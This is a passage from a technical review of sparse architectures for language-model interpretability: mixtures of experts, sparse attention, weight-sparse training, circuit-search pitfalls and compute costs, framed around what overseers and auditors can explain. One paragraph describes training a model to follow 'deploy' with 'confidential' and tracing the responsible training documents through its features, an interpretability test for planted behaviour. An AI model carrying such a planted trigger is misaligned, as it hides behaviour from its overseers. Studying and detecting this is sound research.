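The standard MoE had the best loss but the least readable coordinates. Its readability score was 0.107 lower than the dense model's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.031 to 0.184). In a smaller experiment on one layer, the standard MoE again scored lower, at 0.193 compared with 0.388 for the dense model. Standard MoE routing can therefore make layer outputs harder to read than a dense model's, even when the router separates topics well.

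This is consistent with the evidence that neurons inside experts are clearer, because the coordinates measured here come after the experts' outputs have been added together. The layer outputs of the dense model and the standard MoE have no privileged basis, so there was no reason to expect readable coordinates in either, and rotation barely changed their scores. The gap between the two models' scores reflects how distinctive an arbitrary direction is in each. Descriptions of coordinates in the standard MoE fitted their own passages slightly better than in the dense model (0.63 compared with 0.57), but they also fitted other coordinates' passages much better (0.50 compared with 0.32). Many of the standard MoE's coordinates seem to respond to the same broad kinds of text.

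MoWE has a large advantage over both the dense model and the standard MoE. Rotation removes nearly all of its lead over the dense model and more than half of its lead over the standard MoE, so most of the advantage comes from the coordinates themselves. Mankash and colleagues attribute this to the separate outputs, but sparsity could explain it equally well. Only 5 per cent of MoWE's coordinates are non-zero on any token, compared with nearly all in the other two models. An SAE that was fitted to the dense model's outputs and also kept 38 active entries scored 0.489, statistically indistinguishable from MoWE's 0.523. A useful control would be a standard MoE trained to keep only the 38 largest entries of each layer's output.

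MoWE's readable coordinates came with a smaller improvement in loss. The standard MoE's loss was 0.23 lower than the dense model's, while MoWE's was only 0.035 lower, about 15 per cent of the standard MoE's gain. Part of that difference may be due to size, since the standard MoE had a third more parameters and used 3 per cent more computation per token.

The labels can guide a causal analysis, though the effect in the published example is modest. After "A right angle is 90", the MoWE model gave "degrees" a probability of 0.715. Mankash and colleagues traced a path through four coordinates, in four different layers, whose labels all concerned numbers or measurement. Setting all four to zero had a much larger effect than removing random active coordinates from the same layers. But the probability fell only to 0.670, so the model clearly had other routes to the answer.

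The separation also holds only within a layer. Each entry of the residual stream receives a number from a different expert in each of the 19 layers, and attention adds to it too. The researchers labelled 14,562 combinations of layer and coordinate, about 19 for each of the 768 entries. A label therefore describes what one expert adds to an entry at one layer, but later layers read the entry's running total.

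## Sparse attention and sparse weights

Top-k activation and expert routing limit how many units are active, but not how many other units each active one depends on. In the top-k model of Korznikov and colleagues, only eight neurons per layer are active on a token, but each still computes its input from all 256 entries of the residual stream, which every earlier layer has written to. Someone with a perfect description of a neuron may therefore be unable to say why it activated. Sparse attention and sparse weights address this more directly by limiting the connections.

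### Attention weights that reach zero

An attention head scores each token it can attend to, then turns the scores into weights, usually with a softmax. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every token contributes at least a little.

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed an alternative that can output zeros. Sparsemax picks the weights p that are closest to the scores z, among all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

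sparsemax(z) = argmin |p − z|², which gives pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0).

The threshold τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1.4 and 0, then τ = (2 + 1.4 − 1)/2 = 1.2. The first two tokens get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the third gets zero because its score is below the threshold.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, generalised this to a family called α-entmax, partly because they considered dense attention harder to interpret. For α above 1, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the formula as

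pᵢ = max((α − 1)zᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1)).

With α = 2 this is sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 it becomes softmax. *The Explanation Game* (2020) describes 1.5 as a popular choice. For the same three scores, the weights are:

| Function | Score 2 | Score 1.4 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

With these functions, the number of non-zero weights depends on the scores, whereas top-k selection fixes it in advance. Sparsemax gives zero weight to any token that scores at least 1 below the best one, and entmax with α = 1.5 gives zero to any that scores at least 2 below. A head can therefore concentrate on one token in one sentence and spread its attention over several in the next.

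Martins and Astudillo found that sparsemax performed about as well as softmax at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suggested that the zeros would make a model more interpretable by showing which inputs might matter to a decision.

### Why attention does not point to words

That suggestion has a weakness, because attention usually combines hidden states rather than words. After a network reads "the film was not good", its hidden state for "good" may contain information from "not". If a head then gives all its weight to that state, a reader of the attention weights sees only the word "good", even though the network correctly classified the review as negative.

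*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) measured this mixing in networks that classified film reviews by sentiment and newsgroup posts by topic. Some were transformers and others were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The paper used gradients to estimate how much each input word influenced each hidden state, then calculated how evenly that influence was spread, from 0 (all from one word) to 1 (equal for every word).

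The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. A transformer with sparsemax averaged 0.72 on one set of film reviews, which in a 100-word text would correspond to an even spread over about 28 words. A single non-zero attention weight could then represent more than a quarter of the text.

Meister and colleagues also suspect that sparse attention makes networks mix words more. Their measurements of hidden states do not support this, since sparsemax slightly reduced the spread in five of six comparisons. They also report that words' influence on the final prediction became more evenly spread as attention became sparser, but their figures seem to show the opposite. Larger values of their sparsity setting make attention sparser, and the setting correlates negatively with the spread in all six cases, so either the sign or the conclusion must be wrong.

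Their remaining result is less ambiguous. On film reviews, as attention became sparser, its weights agreed less well with gradient estimates of each word's importance. They acknowledge that these estimates are not a true record of what a network relies on, and they cite *The Explanation Game* as finding that sparse attention did help with explanation under a different measure. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether sparsity makes attention a better guide to which words matter. Either way, sparse attention identifies the hidden states a head used, and someone still has to find out what those states contain.

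### Removing connections from a trained model

Knowing which positions exchange information is useful for mechanistic interpretability, even if the content is unknown. Draye, Lei and colleagues therefore took trained language models and continued training them with a penalty on the number of attention connections (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025).

Each connection between tokens has a gate. The gate between tokens i and j is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key vectors that attention already uses for scoring and σ is the sigmoid function. If their product is 3, the gate is open 95 per cent of the time, and if it is −3, 5 per cent. A closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero. The head applies the gates after the softmax and does not rescale the remaining weights, so a token can receive nothing, whereas sparsemax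 and top-k attention always leave at least one connection.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target. The training procedure automatically puts more emphasis on closing gates when the loss is below the target, and shifts it back to prediction when the loss rises above it.

The paper applies this to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention connections and OLMo kept 0.44 per cent. A 64-token passage, the length used for GPT-2, has 2,080 possible connections from a token to itself or an earlier token, so an average head would keep about five. The targets allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, although the paper's summary describes the original loss as retained.

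The sparse models also had smaller circuits. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 attention heads accounted for 90 per cent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. The nine heads also had a recognisable pattern, in which each token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance. On other tasks, such as working out which person a sentence refers to, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections.

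The reduction in heads is more meaningful than the reduction in connections. The sparse models have a few hundred times fewer active connections overall, so some reduction in the number per circuit is automatic. Circuits actually use a larger share of the active connections in the sparse models than in the dense ones. The researchers also tried two ways of freezing the rest of the model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, which favours small circuits over faithful ones.

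The benefit is clearest when sparse attention is combined with transcoders, which break the MLP layers into describable features. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2, then traced which attention heads carried information from one feature to another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features related to "large" raised the probability of "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80 per cent of this effect, compared with more than forty in the original. All five read from the token "large" and wrote to the last position. Across ten such analyses, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads per link between features, and the computing time fell from hours to minutes.

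An explanation of the sparse model does not necessarily explain the original. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained two transformers to add two-digit numbers. The sparse model looked up the digits to be added in its first layer, and in its second layer it attended to the carry only when there was one. The dense model gave the same answers but spread its attention over every position. An overseer who wants the benefit of sparse attention therefore has to deploy the sparse model.

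Even then, the MLP layers and the residual stream are as dense as before. Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

### Training with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI applied sparsity to every weight in the model. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. All the weights were in use at first, and the share allowed to be non-zero fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero at the end. The researchers also made activations mildly sparse, keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network.

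Sparse weights discourage a network from spreading a concept over many neurons. In the pair code described earlier, each concept activates two neurons, so a later neuron that responds to the concept needs connections to both. If that later neuron has only a few connections, it can respond to twice as many concepts when each concept has its own neuron. A cap on activity does not penalize the extra connections that the pair code requires.

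To find circuits, the researchers gave every node in the model a switch. A node is a neuron, one entry of an attention vector, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switched-off nodes stay at their average value (mean ablation). The researchers then used an optimiser to search for the smallest set of nodes that could be left on while keeping the average loss on a task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

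Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance. By contrast, the top-k story model could still predict "mirror" after Korznikov and colleagues removed the circuit for that word. Among weight-sparse models with the same number of non-zero weights, wider ones had lower loss and smaller circuits, though all the weight-sparse models were small and took far more compute to train than dense ones.

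### How the model closes a string

The clearest circuit decides whether a piece of text in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to look, so it attends to the opening mark.
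3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the current position. A positive value raises the probability of a double mark and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine. That is few enough that a person could reasonably check what the other 32 do. Circuits for more complicated behaviours are harder to check. One that tells flat lists from nested ones has six main channels with 283 connections, and some parts that the researchers left out of their diagram have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

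The researchers could still use the list circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. The full model did make this error on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is a much harder test of an explanation than reproducing behaviour the researchers already knew about.

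### What the cap on activations adds

These models have both sparse weights and sparse activations, so the main comparison does not show how much each contributes. The ablation experiments are more informative because they varied one while holding the other constant. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but increasing it further made the trade-off worse.

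The best level of activation sparsity was also modest. It kept one activation in four, about 250 times the fraction kept by the top-k model of Korznikov and colleagues (8 of 8,192 neurons). Gao and colleagues found that sparse weights allowed more units to be active at once without becoming polysemantic. Making the weights sparser also concentrated residual stream activity more in a few large values, even though nothing in the training required this. Sparse connections therefore seem to produce some activation sparsity. Activation sparsity is less likely to produce sparse connections, since limiting how many neurons are active still lets each neuron read from everything.

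Sparser models had smaller circuits, but they usually did worse on another measure of simplicity. The researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two values to test whether it was enough to know that a node was on or off. Models with more non-zero weights usually tolerated this better. The nodes in the sparsest models seem to have relied more on exact activation strengths, which a short verbal description rarely covers.

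### Circuits for a task the model never learned

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) lists three ways the search for small circuits can succeed for the wrong reasons: the circuits can follow rules that the full model does not use, exploit the rescaling in LayerNorm, or behave differently from the full model on new inputs. All three problems occurred in a replication of the weight-sparse method that used small models trained on simple English stories.

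The replication partly confirmed the main finding. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same task loss. On the third task, distinguishing questions from statements, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

The problem was that the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task that no model had any reason to learn. In the normal task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one, and about 10 nodes were enough. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes followed this rule with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

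The number of possible circuits helps to explain this. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and the optimiser only has to find one set whose effects happen to add up to the desired answer when everything else is frozen. Circuit size is still somewhat informative, since the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the real one. But finding a small circuit that performs a task is not enough to show that the model performs the task that way.

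Nodes also changed roles when the rest of the model was frozen. One node separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. An attention head in the full model attended to the earlier name to determine the pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, but the circuit still produced the right pronoun because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on every token except the name. Someone who read only the circuit would have misdescribed how the head worked in the full model.

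The third problem matters most for an overseer, who needs explanations that hold on new inputs. One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. During the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by either of two rules: match the first person's gender, or choose the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time even when the genders were the same, so it could not have been relying on the second rule alone. Of 100 runs of the search that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, 77 found a circuit that met the target, but many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders were the same.

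LayerNorm explains part of this. Freezing most of a model's nodes shrinks the vector that reaches the final LayerNorm, which scales it back up, amplifying small contributions towards the right answer. With the LayerNorms fixed at the full model's scale, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale improved behaviour on new inputs in a larger model but made it worse in a smaller one.

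The criticism is somewhat weaker because the replication froze nodes at zero, to get smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues say that freezing nodes at their averages, known as mean ablation, is an imperfect test. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which gives supposedly irrelevant nodes values drawn from other inputs.

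This is a fault in the search method, and it does not show that sparse training fails to simplify models. The string and list circuits have better support than most, because the researchers also intervened on individual nodes and tested predictions on the full model. The figure of 16 is less certain, because it compares two models using a method that can find circuits neither model uses, and it is unclear whether the method makes this mistake equally often in both.

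### Removing weights after training

Zhang's own experiments make such a comparison with stricter controls. Zhang trained image classifiers in the ordinary way, removed 70 or 90 per cent of their weights, and then trained them further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang searched for the nodes that reproduced the model's decision about that object.

The search used the model's own decisions as its target, including its mistakes, so a circuit could not score well by being more accurate than the model. Each LayerNorm had to divide by at least as much as it did in the full model, so it could not amplify weak signals. Zhang then trimmed the circuits until they all agreed equally well with their own models before comparing their sizes.

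On these terms, removing weights did not make circuits simpler. A circuit in the dense model contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes on average, and circuits in the sparse models contained between 15.6 and 15.9 per cent. The sparse models' circuits had 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because weights had been removed throughout those models. Without the limit on LayerNorm, the dense model's circuits lost more accuracy than those of the sparsest models, which would have made the sparse circuits look smaller by comparison.

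The circuits also passed a test that a spurious circuit would probably fail. Zhang removed 70 per cent of the weights without further training, then restored only those in one object's circuit. This reversed 93 per cent of the damage, measured by the probability given to the right answer and summed over all objects. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 per cent.

Gao and colleagues trained their models under the sparsity constraint, while Zhang removed weights from dense networks that were already trained. Zhang suggests that this difference explains the conflicting results and proposes training the same classifiers with sparse weights from the start. The degree of sparsity differs too, since even Zhang's sparsest models kept one weight in ten. For these reasons, Zhang's results don't refute those of Gao and colleagues. They do rule out pruning as a shortcut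 to a simpler model, at least for these classifiers, because a model with mostly zero weights can be just as complicated as the dense one it came from.

### What a single weight does

Another way around the problem is to remove one weight at a time and leave the rest of the model intact. This gives the model little room to behave in new ways and requires no search over thousands of nodes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for MLP weights, using text that resembled each model's full training data instead of text from a chosen task.

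The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules, as computer code, describing when that weight matters. One rule might be "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss only to 2.009, the remaining text accounts for 10 per cent. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75 per cent of the effect, the remaining text accounted for at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

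The best of 100 rules may match by luck, so they tested it again on new text. The strictest measure required a rule to pass reliably, on average, over ten new samples. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights with a successful rule.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
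| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest measure, the sparse one had about six times as many describable weights. This is the best evidence that sparse training changes the model itself, not just how easily circuits can be extracted. The absolute percentages are less reliable. They varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The paper's summary gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.

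Descriptions of single weights can also reveal detail that a neuron's label omits. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers. Some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They can refer only to nearby words, so they would miss, for example, a weight that mattered whenever the text was about a person. Some of the undescribed weights may therefore have simple roles that the rules cannot express. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters in a sparse model are easy to explain if the count includes zeros, which do nothing. But an auditor has to explain the weights that do something, and even in the best of these models, 85 per cent of those weights had no description that held up reliably on new text.

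## What sparsity costs in capability and computation

Researchers report the drawbacks of sparsity in measures that are hard to compare, such as points of accuracy lost, extra neurons or the size of an equivalent dense model. A developer deciding whether to build a readable model would mainly want to know how much more computation it needs to perform as well as a dense one.

### Three ways to state a cost

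The simplest comparison is to train a sparse and a dense model of the same size on the same data and measure the difference in loss. Another is to find the size of dense model that matches the sparse model's loss. Elhage and colleagues did this and found that SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Researchers can also compare the training computation that each design needs to reach a given loss. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates this computation as C = M·D, where M is the number of arithmetic operations per token and D is the number of training tokens.

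These measures can give very different impressions of the same model, partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. Tian and colleagues model loss as L = αC^(−β), where C is computation. If β is 0.05, a plausible value for language models, a model whose loss is 2 per cent too high needs 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5, times the computation to make up the difference. At 10 per cent, it needs about 6.7 times.

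When only part of a model is active at a time, its size can also mean either its total parameters or its active ones. Tian and colleagues trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active on each token. After training on the same trillion tokens, it had a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The MoE model needs about three times as much memory as the dense model but only a seventh of the computation.

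Computation need not grow in proportion to the number of neurons. The top-k model of Korznikov and colleagues needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match a dense model with 1,024. It has to compute the input to every neuron to find the eight strongest, but then needs only eight columns of the output matrix. With 256 entries in the residual stream, that takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token, compared with 0.52 million in the dense layer. The sparse layer therefore needs at least four times the computation of the dense one, and eight times if the hardware does not skip the zeros.

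### Why scattered zeros save so little

A graphics processor gets most of its speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion, according to Gao and colleagues. A program that picks out non-zero numbers one by one has to use the slower part, which is about a sixteenth as fast. Gao and colleagues found this method worthwhile only when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were non-zero.

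Skipping empty blocks does not help when the zeros are scattered. A block of 128 by 256 has 32,768 weights. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, the block has about 33 non-zero weights on average, and the chance that it has none is less than one in a hundred trillion. Nvidia's chips support one regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four, but this can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less.

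It is easier to save computation with inactive neurons than with scattered zero weights, because each inactive neuron makes a whole column of the output matrix unnecessary. This works well for a single token, but developers usually process many tokens together. If 30 of a layer's 5,632 neurons were active on each token, and different tokens activated unrelated neurons, a batch of 128 tokens would use about half of the neurons and a batch of 1,000 would use nearly all of them. Tokens from the same text share more active neurons than this, but the saving still shrinks as batches grow.

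### Sparsity for speed

Most work on activation sparsity aims to reduce the computation needed to run models. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues replaced the smoother activation functions in existing models with ReLU and trained the models on another 30 billion tokens. They then added ReLUs after the normalisation layers, so that the inputs to attention and MLP layers also contained zeros, and trained on 50 billion tokens.

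| Model | MLP neurons at zero | Operations per token (billions) | Mean accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, ReLU in MLP layers | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, further ReLUs | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, ReLU in MLP layers | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, further ReLUs | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

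Conversion lowered accuracy by about two points and removed more than half of the computation. Part of the accuracy loss may come from the short retraining, since Mirzadeh and colleagues found little difference between activation functions when they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch.

Whether conversion counts as a loss depends on the comparison. A fully converted OPT model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 53.1 per cent, 1.4 points below the original. But it used less computation per token than the unconverted model with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 50.7 per cent. Computation here means the number of operations, which Mirzadeh and colleagues consider a good proxy for speed when a model generates text one token at a time.

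Cetin and colleagues aimed to make sparse networks faster on large batches, where standard software for sparse matrices can be slower than dense multiplication. They wrote new kernels, the low-level programs that run on a graphics processor. The processor already computes activations in blocks, so their kernel packs each block's non-zero values together as soon as it computes them, without a separate pass over the data. For training, they store tokens with few active neurons in a compact table and handle the other tokens as dense rows.

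With a mild L1 penalty, more than 99 per cent of neurons were inactive, but the models processed text only 17 to 21 per cent faster and used 12 to 17 per cent less energy per token. Training was 1.5 per cent slower for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 21.9 per cent faster for the one with 2 billion. Mean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

The gain is small relative to the sparsity partly because some dense computation is needed to determine which neurons are active. A gated MLP layer has three matrices of equal size and must use one of them in full. If MLP layers account for 80 per cent of the computation, as Cetin and colleagues estimate for larger models, eliminating the computation for the other two would only slightly more than double the speed.

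Higher loss may offset even the measured gain. Cetin and colleagues describe an increase in loss of up to 2 per cent as negligible. If β is 0.05, making up a 1 per cent increase would take about 22 per cent more computation, enough to cancel the training speedup of their largest model. They recommend a milder penalty than the one for which they report the 2 per cent limit, so the actual increase is probably smaller.

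Both papers evaluate sparsity by accuracy and efficiency, not by whether people can describe the neurons. When Cetin and colleagues call sparsity "an interpretable lens on model behavior", they mean that the number of active neurons shows where a model uses more computation.

### Why developers adopted mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts suits the hardware because each expert is a dense block, and the processor can run all the tokens sent to one expert together. It also improves performance for a given amount of computation, since the model can store more in its parameters without using all of them on every token. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to measure this advantage and found that it grew as the share of active experts fell and as the training budget rose.

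They found that experts are most efficient within a certain range of sizes. In a model with a residual stream of 2,048 entries, the most efficient experts would have roughly 340 to 510 neurons each. Making experts much smaller to try to give each one a single meaning would therefore reduce efficiency.

Mack and colleagues explain why very small, rarely used units are slow. The processor has to load an expert's weights from memory before running it, which is worthwhile only if many tokens in the batch use them. With 896 experts and 16 active per token, a batch of 100,000 tokens gives each expert about 1,800 tokens on average. A unit that responds only to one moderately famous person might never be active in the batch. Units need to be specific to be readable, but specific units take the most time to load relative to how much they are used.

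Researchers have not settled how the advantage of MoE models changes with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law, which would make the advantage a roughly fixed factor. Tian and colleagues' measurements imply that the advantage keeps growing with scale.

Developers now activate only a few per cent of their largest models' parameters for each token. The earlier DeepSeekMoE used 2.8 billion of its 16 billion, or 17.5 per cent. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that uses 32 billion of 1 trillion, or 3.2 per cent. Its successor, *Kimi K3*, selects 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7 per cent. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the same figures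 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November 2026 that model led the open-weight models in a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents. Its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when stored at 4 bits each.

For an overseer, the number of active parameters matters more than the percentage that are active. Between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, the percentage barely changed, but the number of parameters active for each token more than tripled.

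### The Parity Transformer

Mack and colleagues designed the Parity Transformer to make fine-grained sparsity practical. It has a sparse bottleneck before every MLP layer. In the main version, the bottleneck replaces the layer's input vector with a weighted sum of 48 directions from a dictionary of more than 32,000, so all the information the layer uses has to pass through those 48 directions.

The codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues work similarly but store every direction. In a model with 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, a dictionary of this size and the weights for choosing from it would add about 3.2 billion parameters to the original 1.3 billion.

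Mack and colleagues instead compute each direction from its position in the dictionary, written as a binary number. For each coordinate of the direction, a fixed rule selects some of the bits and counts the ones. The coordinate is +1/√d if the count is even and −1/√d if it is odd, where d is the length of the residual vector. In 1011, for example, the first, second and fourth bits include two ones, so a coordinate that uses them is positive. The first, third and fourth bits include three, so a coordinate that uses those is negative. The choice of bits comes from the theory of error-correcting codes and guarantees that any two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of at most 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.045 when d is 2,048.

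The model also avoids scoring every direction. A three-level version first picks the 16 largest coordinates of the incoming vector. Each leads to 256 candidates on the next level, so the model scores 4,096 directions there instead of 32,768. It keeps the best 32 and searches a third level of 131,072 directions in the same way. The drawback is that a feature can be active only if the search reaches it through an active feature on the level above.

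The directions have no meaning before training. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire readable meanings if a model has to use them sparsely. They found that most directions had one meaning when their activation was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative, so they counted each direction as two features.

They trained models of two sizes on 20 billion tokens of educational web text and compared them with dense models of the same sizes.

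| | 203 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a dense model needed for a similar loss | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Extra tokens for the Parity Transformer | 9.4 times | 6.7 times |
| Training time per token, relative to dense | 1.47 times | 1.22 times |
| Total training cost, relative to dense | about 14 times | about 8 times |

Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 for the larger model, but the 14 comes from the smaller one. Storing the dictionary instead of computing it would have made training 4.6 times slower per token than dense training for the smaller model and 3.2 times slower for the larger one. Most of the remaining extra training time comes from the extra tokens, which better software can't remove.

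These ratios depend heavily on the dense models' learning-rate schedules. Training normally ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, which lowers the loss. The larger dense model in the table followed a schedule designed to end at 3 billion tokens. Another dense run, on a 26-billion-token schedule, took 6.8 billion tokens to reach a similar loss. Using that run as the baseline would have reduced the overhead from 6.7 to 2.9, so the researchers rightly chose the stricter comparison. At the smaller size, however, they stopped the dense model 2.1 billion tokens into a 10-billion-token schedule, so a shorter schedule would probably raise the overhead above 14.

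The larger dense model also had only 2.3 training tokens per parameter, when a common rule is about 20. With the same computation, a dense model a third of the size could have trained on three times as many tokens and would probably have had a lower loss. At 1.3 billion parameters, the sparse model therefore probably requires more than 8 times the computation of the best dense alternative. The apparent fall in this multiple between the two sizes is weak evidence that it would keep falling.

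Mack and colleagues compared the readability of the Parity Transformer's features with that of SAEs fitted to the dense models. On a standard set of SAE tests, the Parity Transformer's single features were better at detecting known concepts. They also showed almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower one activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "snake". But the Parity Transformer's features had lower automated interpretation scores than both kinds of SAE. Of the measures tested, this is the closest to the one used for top-k neurons, and by this measure the Parity Transformer was less readable than a dense model with an SAE, despite needing more computation.

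The Parity Transformer needed fewer feature edits than the SAEs on all three tasks to change a prediction, such as which pronoun follows "The nurse said that". The count favours it, though, because replacing one active feature with another takes one edit in the Parity Transformer and two in an SAE. One of the tasks also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts.

In a steering test, a language model scored how far text moved towards a target concept, from 0 to 2. The Parity Transformer scored about 0.23 and the dense model with an SAE about 0.18, both low, and the Parity Transformer's text stayed more fluent. In another test, Mack and colleagues trained a model to follow "deploy" with "confidential", then used its features to search for the training documents responsible for this behavior. The Parity features performed about as well as SAE features, but most of the documents retrieved with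 either were unrelated.

Most of these tests used a version of the larger model trained with extra loss terms meant to improve its features. That version had a slightly higher loss than the dense model and completed 26.4 per cent of LAMBADA passages correctly, compared with the dense model's 29.3 per cent. The researchers estimated training compute from a different version, which did better than the dense model on both measures, so the features they tested probably take somewhat more compute to train than they estimated.

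### The cost of weight-sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The extra computation to run them matters a great deal because a widely used model processes text for as long as it is in service. The Parity Transformer needs extra tokens only during training, and its overhead per token is modest.

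Better kernels would remove only part of the inefficiency of weight-sparse training. To decide which weights should be non-zero, the training method calculates updates for all of them, including those currently at zero, which requires multiplying two dense matrices. The optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight, and discarding most of these averages made training worse. The models also start dense, so much of the computation happens before there are many zeros to exploit. Gao and colleagues think engineers can solve some of these problems, but consider it impossible for this kind of model to match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

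They therefore do not propose weight sparsity as a way to build the most capable models. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the part of the sparse model that records whether a string began with a single or double quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on Python code. If the method works for more complicated behaviour, developers could keep an efficient model and use the extra computation that sparsity requires only where they need an explanation.

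### Costs and measured gains

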